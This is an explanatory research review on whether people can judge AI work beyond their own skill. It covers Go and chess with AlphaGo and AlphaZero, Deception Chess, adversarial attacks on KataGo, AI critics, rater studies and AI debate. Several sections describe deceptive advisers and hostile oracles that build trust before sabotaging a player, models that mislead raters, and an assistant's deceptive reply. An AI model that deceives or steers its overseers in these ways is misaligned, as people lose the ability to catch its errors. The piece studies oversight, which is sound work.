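The new reviewer was much harsher about delays, where people must decide how long is too long, but nearly agreed with the original reviewer about whether the video froze and was less likely to report a critical failure. A single adjustment for strictness would therefore not have been enough. To separate differences between reviewers from changes in the agent, a company needs some reviewers to score the same batches, as happened here. Zhang and Esposito also analyzed only the scores from the original reviewer, who had scored every batch, and found a similar improvement of 0.124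 standard deviations a month.

Overlapping reviewers can't reveal a change in standards that they all share. The agent would have improved more than the study suggests if they had all gradually become stricter, as Arena's voters did, and less if they had all become more lenient. Rescoring old recordings would help show whether their standards changed. Support requests about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to requests about technical problems, which is some outside evidence that the improvement was real, but the mix of candidates was also changing.

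The reviewers also gave each interview an overall mark from 1 to 10, and these marks showed no clear improvement even after the same adjustment. Perhaps the reviewers expected more as the agent improved and so gave it the same marks for better work. Or perhaps the rubric left out something that mattered to them. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Better answers can be harder to rank

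Ratings can change even when raters' standards don't. When Meta's annotators compared answers from successive versions of Llama 2, they rated their preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". According to *Llama 2* (2023), the share in the last category rose as the models improved.

This change in relative judgements doesn't show that annotators had raised their standards. Even with unchanged standards, people should be less sure which answer is better when both are good and nearly equal, or when one contains an error they can't find. Meta's labels don't distinguish between these two cases, although the undetected error is much more worrying.

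Annotators also seem to have written harder questions over time, since Meta's reward models gave progressively lower scores to the answers in newer batches. Harder questions alone could have made the answers more difficult to compare, so the finding describes Meta's whole process and doesn't isolate changes in its annotators.

Meta's reward model learned little in training from annotators' choices between answers of similar quality. Annotators had to choose an answer even when they were unsure. For helpfulness, the model agreed with them 80.7% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 54.7% when the difference was negligible, where guessing would give 50%. Annotators also agreed with one another less often on close pairs.

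*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for its next generation of models, Meta made the questions more complex as the models improved and discarded pairs with similar answers. Harder questions can make differences between answers visible again. Discarding similar pairs removes many uninformative labels, but it could also remove pairs in which a subtle error determines which answer is better. Discarding these pairs also doesn't correct the labels of annotators who are confident but wrong.

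### Separating higher expectations from better detection

Answers with known flaws can show whether raters have become stricter or more discerning, but only if developers mix them with sound ones. Suppose a group of raters judges such a mixed set, then judges a similar set a year later:

| | Sound answers rejected | Flawed answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | 40% |
| A year later, if only expectations have risen | 25% | 64% |
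| A year later, if only detection has improved | 10% | 64% |

These invented figures assume that raters' impressions of sound and flawed answers each follow a bell curve with the same spread. In the middle row, raters distinguish sound answers from flawed ones no better than before, and they reject more flawed answers only because they reject more of everything. In the last row, they have learned to recognise the errors, and they still treat sound answers as they did in the first year.

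Someone who looked only at the flawed answers would see the same rise, from 40% to 64%, in both cases. Arena's data are even less informative because nobody marked which answers contained errors.

Training rewards errors that raters miss, and only better detection prevents this. Whether people can detect errors in work beyond their own ability is a separate question from how much they expect of that work.

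## Can people judge play stronger than their own?

Chess and Go are good tests of this question because computers play both far better than people, and every game ends in a result that can prove a spectator wrong. The evidence is mixed. Players can recognise good moves that they wouldn't have found alone, but a leading professional thought one of the most famous moves in Go was a transmission error, and the commentators on that game couldn't tell who was winning. Small experiments suggest that strong players can learn some of a program's ideas, but this doesn't show that they can catch its mistakes.

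### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4-1 in Seoul. Experts who knew it had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5-0 had still doubted it could beat Lee. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, published that January, the secretary general of the International Go Federation gave each side a 50% chance, and Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, said he would bet on Lee.

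Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround more territory than their opponent. Territory is easiest to enclose near the edges, so players usually fight for the corners and sides first. In the second game, Lee had just placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. On move 37, AlphaGo put a black stone diagonally next to it, on the fifth line. Players call this a shoulder hit and normally use it closer to the edge. AlphaGo's move seemed to let Lee take a large territory down the right side in return for vague influence over the centre.

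*Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written before the third game, reports that Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating, thought somebody had relayed the move incorrectly. He would have expected a stone lower down, supporting the black group in the corner. The blogger at first took it for a beginner's move. Lee took more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes to reply, then declined the territory on offer because he felt he had to defend against the new stone's influence further up the board.

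Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, later said that the move "goes against all conventional teaching" (quoted in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*). After the match, Google reported AlphaGo's estimate that a human would play it one time in 10,000. That figure measures only how unusual the move was, though people sometimes mistake it for AlphaGo's chance of winning. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win.

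Redmond soon changed his mind about AlphaGo's play. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a diary of the match, quotes him on the second game: "There was a great beauty to the opening." But by then he knew that AlphaGo had won, so he may have come to understand its play or may simply have trusted the result. The professionals had more trouble judging the play before they knew the result. American Go E-Journal reported that AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning was high from about halfway through, when the commentators couldn't tell which player was ahead.

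Even the result of a game doesn't settle whether one move was good, since a player can win despite a mistake. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later called move 37 the critical move that helped AlphaGo win. The *Stonefight* post disputed this because an expert commentary had put Lee ahead for several stretches after it. The post also raised the question of who, other than AlphaGo, could check the human commentators.

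AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a newer program, would have made one other exchange of stones first and then played exactly the same move. Strong modern programs also rate some alternatives about equally good. People know mostly from these programs that the move was sound but probably didn't decide the game.

The professionals were sometimes right about strange moves. In the fourth game, commentators thought AlphaGo had made a mistake on move 79, right after Lee's brilliant reply, and AlphaGo lost. In the fifth, Redmond thought move 48 looked like a similar mistake, but according to Google's diary it might have been a creative new idea, and AlphaGo won. Experts could tell when AlphaGo had played an odd move, but they found it much harder to tell whether the move was a blunder.

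### What approval would have taught AlphaGo

According to Google's *AlphaGo*, DeepMind first trained the program to imitate people, using 30 million moves by human experts, until it could predict the human move 57% of the time. The program then played thousands of games against itself and adjusted its play by trial and error. This second stage was essential, because a perfect imitator of human players would have chosen move 37 about once in 10,000 such positions.

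Suppose DeepMind had instead asked professionals to compare moves as AlphaGo played them, and nine out of ten preferred the conventional move to the shoulder hit. The formula that reward models use would score the conventional move higher by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. Training on those scores would make AlphaGo play the shoulder hit less often. Asking 1,000 more professionals with the same education would only make the reward model's estimate of their preference more precise.

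Training on wins is slower but avoids the professionals' prejudice. If the shoulder hit won 52% of games from this position and the conventional move won 50%, one game would reveal almost nothing about the difference. After 5,000 games with each move, the standard error of the difference would be about one percentage point, so a two-point advantage would start to stand out from chance. A program can play that many games against itself without needing people to judge the move.

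AlphaGo would still have learned a lot from professionals' approval, because most of what they believe about Go is true. But their approval would have been a poor guide where AlphaGo understood the game better than they did. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones in a row along the second line from the edge. According to a Go proverb, the second line brings only defeat, and the stones enclosed just four points of territory. Most players would have rejected the idea at once. But the stones kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo gradually turned this into a winning advantage.

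A rater who waited until the end of that game could have learned from the result and approved the plan. The same professional's verdicts could therefore train an agent quite differently depending on whether the protocol requires them after each move or after the game.

### Advisers who want you to lose

A rater can also get help from a stronger player, though the helper may be dishonest. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes testing this with oracles, AI systems that can only exchange messages with people. A chess player receives advice from an oracle that plays far better than anyone in the game. A friendly oracle's advice is meant to help the player win, and a hostile oracle's is meant to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of getting each kind but not which kind is giving the advice.

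Miller and colleagues would set the odds that an oracle is friendly so that ignoring all advice works better than always following it. Suppose the player wins half of all games alone, 99% when following a friendly oracle and none when following a hostile one. If 30% of oracles are friendly, a player who always follows the advice wins about 30% of games, compared with 50% for ignoring it. A player who could always tell which oracles were friendly would follow only those and win about 65% (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.647). In this example, telling friendly oracles from hostile ones can therefore raise the win rate by at most about 15 percentage points over ignoring all advice.

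To find out whether players use the advice, the researchers suggest having them choose a move before seeing the advice, then letting them keep that move or switch to one the oracle proposes. Developers would first train the oracles with AI players, because training takes millions of games, and people would replace the AI players later.

The best move can look bizarre to a person, as AlphaGo's move 37 did, and a hostile oracle can give any reassurance that a friendly one can. A friendly oracle may therefore have to recommend a slightly worse move that the player will accept. A hostile oracle needs moves that look good for a while and fail later, which takes knowledge of people as well as chess. If it gives good advice for too long to win trust, the player may reach a position that is easy to win without further help.

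### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023 a small group of volunteers tried something similar, with people as the advisers. In each game, a weak player faced a chess computer and had three advisers, one honest and two who secretly wanted the player to lose. The player and advisers discussed the moves in an online chat.

Alex, the player in the first game, had a rating of very roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers had ratings of up to about 1,600. The organiser estimated the computer's rating at 1,200 to 1,300. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about one point from every 11 games. Alex won, but *Deception Chess*, the organiser's account, reports that he thought aphyer, one of the deceivers, was 70% likely to be the honest adviser.

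Alex concentrated more on the moves than on working out who was lying. He treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal and avoided positions that looked risky. The advisers kept proposing moves that he recognised as good but wouldn't have considered himself, and he found comparing moves much easier than coming up with the best one. Optimists about human oversight would predict this.

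Luck also helped him. At move 21 the honest adviser recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer, the deceiver, also thought it was the best move, but he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, so Alex played something safer. A chess program later showed that the aggressive move was a blunder because the queen really could have been trapped. Later in the game, the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simpler ending. He still believed this was right, but everyone was too suspicious to listen.

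The deceivers also ran out of time. Aphyer had planned to win Alex's trust with good advice and then betray it near the end, but the computer played so badly that the game ended first. He thought he could probably have sabotaged Alex if the game had lasted another 15 moves. The organiser called the result encouraging but warned that the skill gap was smaller than he had wanted, that three hours was short, and that a real AI system would have many more chances to deceive people and might need to succeed only once.

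The gap in skill was wider in the second game, and the player, Max, lost. He was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1,900. He misread the notation and played at least one move by mistake, so deception did not cause all of his trouble. Near the end, a deceptive adviser told him to capture a rook, which left his queen where the computer could take it. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder. The group was short of time, and Max took the rook.

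Afterwards Max said he was sure this adviser had been lying. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but when he learned this, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence. Yet Max had lost, while Alex had won despite trusting a liar. Identifying the liars does little to help a player who can't tell which move to make instead.

The organiser worried that the larger gap had favoured the deceivers. Max couldn't follow more than a move or two of analysis, so the advisers argued about general strategy, where the honest one found it harder to show that he was right. Some readers thought the confusion over notation spoiled the test. Others replied that people supervising advanced AI will be confused and short of time too, so the confusion belonged in the experiment. The organiser arranged only two games, which are too few to settle much.

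### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

If stronger players are better judges, improving judges' play would help. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach four of the world's best chess players ideas from the self-taught program AlphaZero.

They first had to find the ideas. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. Each position it considers produces a pattern of activity inside its neural network, which is a long list of numbers. Call the pattern z⁺ for a position on the preferred continuation and z⁻ for the matching position on a rejected one. The researchers looked for another list of numbers, v, such that

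v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A v that satisfies this measures something the preferred plan has more of, such as active pieces. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way. Among the lists that worked, the researchers took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which makes most entries zero and keeps the concept simple.

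This produced far too many candidates, many of them familiar or useful in only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in three ways:

- They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the ideas would be ones it had learned late in training.
- They trained a weaker version of the network on examples of each concept and tested it on new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
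- They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games, which removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Fewer than two in 100 candidates passed both of the last two tests.

The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's choice and its main calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

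| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles per round | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 | 1 |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, one by only a single puzzle, but the second set may have been easier than the first. The main account of the study describes no control group, such as grandmasters who practised on unrelated positions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the concepts rather than from practice or easier puzzles. Schut and colleagues did make that comparison for the weaker network, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

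The grandmasters' comments are better evidence of understanding. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, then retreated to that same square after Black attacked it with a pawn. The pawn's advance weakened Black's defences and allowed White to sacrifice the queen profitably a few moves later. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained what the pawn move had changed.

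Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but afterwards missed its move in a new puzzle on the same concept. Several mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final round but played something else, perhaps because of older habits.

This study counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. That is a reasonable measure in chess, where AlphaZero's results show how strong it is. But learning to agree with an agent doesn't teach raters to notice when it is wrong, which they also need to do.

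### Can a program explain its moves?

The grandmasters had to work out each idea from examples because a chess program gives a move and an evaluation but no reason. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses language models to supply the reasons. The explanations use motifs, which are simple features that a position either has or lacks, such as a trapped bishop or a king under attack.

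The test for a motif compared positions that followed the program's best move with positions that followed a worse one. A good motif should be present in the first group and absent from the second. To catch superficial explanations, the test also included a third group, in which play began with the best move but a later mistake lost the advantage. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" correctly separated the first two groups, but the pawn was still on d6 after the mistake, so it couldn't have been the reason for the advantage.

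Press and Golubev scored each motif by its accuracy on new positions, using its lowest result from the three groups. When they asked leading models for explanations directly, Claude Fable 5 averaged only 3.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 6.2%. They then had each model propose motifs one at a time, tested the motifs on 200,000 positions, and kept those that appeared more often in winning positions than in losing ones. Choosing explanations from these lists raised Fable 5's score to 29.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 20.5%.

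All eight models improved, but even the best still did badly on at least one group of positions. The explanations describe what tends to be true after a good move, and Press and Golubev don't claim that these explanations match the program's calculations.

Fifteen titled players then compared the new explanations with the ones the models had given when simply asked. They preferred the new ones 59.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%), so the true figure could be 50%. Two players who answered the same question agreed 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On questions where everyone agreed, they preferred the new explanations 74.6% of the time, but that figure comes from only 71 answers and its interval also includes 50%.

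If chess masters barely agree on which explanation is better, their approval is a weak guide to which is true. The study also didn't test whether reading the explanations helped the masters choose better moves or spot a program's errors.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go offers a much larger record of people learning from programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to generate 58 billion alternative patterns of play, then compared the win rates of the human moves with those of the program's.

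Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these moves became associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that AI encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore, although the timing alone doesn't prove this.

AlphaGo often invaded a corner early in the game in a way that players had long considered bad, but it left out some of the usual follow-up moves. Baker and Fan report that by April 2017 at least one professional had already tried the idea in an official game. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, his commentary on the program's games against itself, Fan still reassures readers that one of White's early moves "is no misprint".

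Players who make better moves don't necessarily have better judgement, because they can memorise an opening that a program recommends without knowing why it works. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who train every day with KataGo and reproduce its suggestions, and reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches AI's choices more than 37% of the time. In a 2026 article for MIT Technology Review, quoted on a chess forum by towforce (2026) in *Article*, Michelle Kim writes that even top players don't understand all of AI's moves. One of them told her that learning from it was less about reasoning through each move than about developing a gut feeling.

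An intuition like that may still be useful to a rater. Go professionals relied on intuition before AlphaGo, and practice against a strong program can improve that intuition by giving quick feedback on each guess. But the rater then depends on the program's feedback, which may sometimes be wrong.

### Weaknesses that experts missed

After losing the second game, Lee joked that he must have lost because he couldn't find AlphaGo's weakness, according to Future of Life Institute's *the human dethroning continues*. He found one three days later, when his 78th move in the fourth game led AlphaGo into an error.

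The experts who studied KataGo's games had overlooked a much larger weakness. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published an attack using a program they had trained only to beat KataGo. The program was poor at ordinary Go, and human amateurs could beat it, but it won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that was stronger than any human. It drew KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. People then learned the trick and used it without a computer's help.

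Developers have had trouble removing this kind of weakness. In follow-up work published in 2024, the researchers tested three defences. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat all three. Professionals can still occasionally outcalculate the best programs in sharp tactical fights, though the programs are far better overall.

A rater can't assume that the stronger player is always right. A rater who criticised move 37 would have been wrong, but even an amateur would have been right to warn that KataGo's ring was about to be captured. Experts missed this weakness because it hardly ever came up in ordinary games. Once someone had created the right position, the danger was comparatively easy to see.

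### What a board game leaves out

Go and chess players can settle an argument about an unfamiliar move by finishing the game, playing thousands more from the same position, or checking it with a program whose strength they know from its results. Someone judging an economic policy can't replay it thousands of times. If AlphaGo's commentators had been rating an economic policy, their doubts might have been the final judgment on it, whether or not they were correct.

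AlphaGo's training also rewarded wins rather than spectators' approval, so it made strange moves when they worked and didn't learn to make bad moves look natural, as an agent trained on approval might. Professionals' success in learning from AlphaGo is therefore weak evidence of how they would cope with an agent that had learned from their mistakes in judging it.

The deceivers in Deception Chess tried to exploit their player's mistakes, but they were amateurs improvising over one afternoon. Aphyer thought he had played so badly that the game showed little about a superhuman deceiver. A hostile oracle like the one Miller and colleagues proposed would be a harder test, because it could practise on the people it advises and learn which bad moves they accept.

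## Does AI help make raters better judges?

A rater who can't follow an agent's work may still be able to judge it with help from another AI system. But in the most detailed recent study, this help mainly made raters agree with the model more often, including when the model was wrong. Debate has produced better results, the clearest of which come from a trial with human debaters who had read a story that the judge hadn't.

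Researchers have tried four main kinds of help:

- A critic reads the work and points out its faults.
- A helper suggests several possible answers with a reason for each, and the rater chooses one.
- A helper splits the question into smaller ones, answers some of them and leaves the rest to the rater.
- Two models argue for different answers in a debate, and the rater decides which one won.

### Critics find faults, but people must still judge them

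AI critics can already find many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. For the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that flagged everything would have scored well.

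False alarms waste a rater's time and can mislead. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The top-rated human reviewers' criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time. Three AI reviewers' criticisms were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often, although the AI reviewers raised more significant problems. A rater relying on them would have to identify the roughly one in six criticisms that were wrong.

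The AI conference AAAI tried out AI reviews for its 2026 meeting. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). This doesn't show that reading the AI reviews helped anyone judge the papers better. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 result in which CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code, improved individual people's performance, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

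Even experts miss many of an AI judge's mistakes. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in its output, and experts checking it objected to 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct output. If one output in ten were wrong, an expert checking 100 outputs at these rates would raise about 13 objections, nine of them mistaken, and miss five or six of the ten errors.

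### How help affected 416 raters

Average accuracy can't show whether help improves discernment, because it combines how often raters are right when the model is right with how often they are right when the model is wrong. If the model is right a share *a* of the time, then

overall accuracy = *a* × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 - *a*) × (accuracy when the model is wrong)

A rater who copies the model's answers scores 100% on the questions the model gets right and 0% on those it gets wrong. If the model is more accurate than the rater, copying raises the rater's average score, but the copied ratings can't correct any of the model's mistakes.

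Shi and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy on 3,957 items from eight datasets. For some items, raters judged whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, and for others, whether an assistant's last message was deceptive. The rest included questions about facts, cultural knowledge and which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers recruited 416 raters through the website Prolific and collected 35,613 judgements. At least three people judged each item without help, three with candidate answers and three with the question split up. The most common answer in each group counted as its verdict.

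Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence so that raters wouldn't just pick its top answer. For the split questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the subquestions and filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit.

The table compares the raters with each model's own answers. The figures for when the model is right follow from the paper's other numbers.

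| Raters | Model | Right when the model is right | Right when the model is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| No help | Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Split questions | Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed with AI help, but on items the model got wrong, raters without help were right more than a third of the time and raters with help only about a fifth of the time. Some of the errors that raters with help missed concerned safety. Raters without help recognised unsafe detailed plans for the robot 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for raters given candidate answers and 84.9% for raters given split questions.

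The effect varied a lot between tasks. On questions about when law or medicine should treat groups of people differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. On one set of factual questions, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points.

### How the help misled people

In one conversation from the deception dataset, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched the user's demographic group. The assistant picked "statistically less likely", which presumes that the user is male. When the user asked about gender, the assistant replied that it had no information. All three raters who worked without AI help recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet's favoured answer was that the reply was truthful, though it also listed the correct reading. Two of the three raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions judged that the assistant had not been deceptive.

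When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but the right answer was also on the list, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on the items about users' preferences. They didn't know which answer Sonnet favoured, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. Perhaps Sonnet gave more persuasive reasons for its favourite, or perhaps the raters found the same mistake tempting.

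The split questions often left raters little to do. On cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subquestions. On other items, splitting the question led raters to approach it differently. One item asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after one person and 60 years after another. Each of the three raters started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each reached a different wrong answer. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters never saw it.

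### The gain nobody could collect

People and models make different mistakes, so combining their judgments could help a great deal, an idea researchers call human-AI complementarity. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items, and raters without help were right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore be right on 78.0%.

AI help reduces this potential gain. Raters who saw candidate answers were right on only 20.6% of the items Sonnet got wrong, or about 7.1% of all items, so choosing perfectly between their answers and Sonnet's would give about 72.4% accuracy.

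In practice, nobody knows which source to believe. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic rules for choosing, most of them based on how confident the model or the raters were. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, even the best rule for each did 0.3 points worse on average than whichever source was better alone. On items kept aside for testing, the best combination of Sonnet and unaided raters scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for a perfect choice between them.

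These rules fail when the model is confidently wrong. One rule measured Sonnet's confidence by how consistently it answered the same question five times. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule kept that answer even though the raters were right.

### How much the comparison proves

The study was observational. The researchers ran each condition as a separate Prolific study, and their records don't show whether they assigned people randomly. For the robot tasks, 11 people made all the unaided judgements, while 43 worked with split questions. Differences between the two groups could account for some of the results.

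Differences between the groups of raters probably don't explain the main pattern. A less able group would have done worse whether the model was right or wrong, but raters with help did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, as people following its advice would.

The advice raters saw also didn't always match the answers the models gave on their own. On the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped raters. This may be why candidate answers hurt raters' judgments so much on the factual questions, and a model with web access might help more there.

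Small data-handling errors can also reverse such a result. The researchers' software at first discarded 25.8% of the cultural answers from raters without help because of their format, but only 0.08% of those from raters with split questions. This error accounted for most of the apparent advantage of splitting the question on that dataset until the researchers corrected it.

### Deferring to the model

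Earlier results from Bowman and colleagues (2022) had been more hopeful, with people using an unreliable model outperforming both people alone and the model alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the conversations from that study. People who got an exam question right had sent the model fewer messages on average than those who got it wrong (4.5 against 5.6), and people did best on questions where they had sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

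A rough calculation shows how much that strategy could raise scores. Someone who knows the answers to 43% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as people working alone did on the exam questions. If this person takes the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on 66% of those questions, as it was overall, the score rises to about 80%. That is better than the 75% that people using the model scored, and it requires no ability to spot the model's errors. The strategy depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't, so the rater adds nothing once the model knows everything the rater knows.

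The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since a hard question would lead to both a longer conversation and a wrong answer. The explanation also doesn't fit the other half of the 2022 study, where people answered questions about stories they had no time to read. Nobody could have known those answers in advance, and the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people discussed two-option questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it were right 69% of the time. Others who also saw a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy alone.

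People had much more time in the main experiment. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. The researchers had told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received research suggestions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

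The suggestions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't, and always agreeing with GPT-4 would have scored 75%. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs.

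Some of that extra confidence may have been reasonable. If a source is usually right and an honest search turns up nothing against it, trusting it a little more makes sense. People's research also helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, since their confidence rose less for the wrong ones. But their confidence still rose on average for wrong answers, the ones they most needed to catch. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better by researching first.

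### Two sides before a judge

Debate would give the rater an AI agent trained to find the evidence against an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue over a question in short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and only that agent wins.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents debating where a person should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent has nothing left to say that could change the person's mind.

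The person needs to read only one of the many possible debates about Alaska and Bali. If each of six turns offered ten possible statements, there would be a million possible debates. The one debate is still good evidence if both agents are skilled, because each chose the statements most likely to win. If Alice could have raised a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have done so.

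Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical example in which the method works exactly. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to about a million. The judge can't test every number, so Alice must also state how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

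Most arguments don't break down so neatly. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle. The method also needs some facts that the agents can't fake. If the person planning the holiday can't check how long a passport takes, Bob can lie about it without being caught.

### What happened when people judged debates

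Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested whether debate helps judges, using human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, and the judge, who had not, had to answer a question about it. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, some judges heard from only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

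Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time with a single adviser. The debates were also about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. With a single adviser, 52% of the mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect that as debaters and advisers become more skilled, debates will become more reliable and single advisers less reliable. When GPT-4 did the arguing, however, debate did no better than a single adviser.

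The human debates also gave judges quotations from a story they couldn't otherwise see. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debates with AI judges, including some where the judge had the same information as the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate in Kenton's study had little advantage over simply answering the question and sometimes made judges less accurate.

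Carro and colleagues then ran a trial with 507 people and no hidden text. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for each statement, in three turns of up to 100 words, and the person chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

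Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92) after a debate. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is encouraging but not strong evidence. Guessing would give 50%, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better. The debate group also began below 50%, so even people who changed their minds at random would have tended to improve, which was not true of the group with a single adviser. The difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance.

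Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined several people's answers after the debate and gave more weight to confident ones. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

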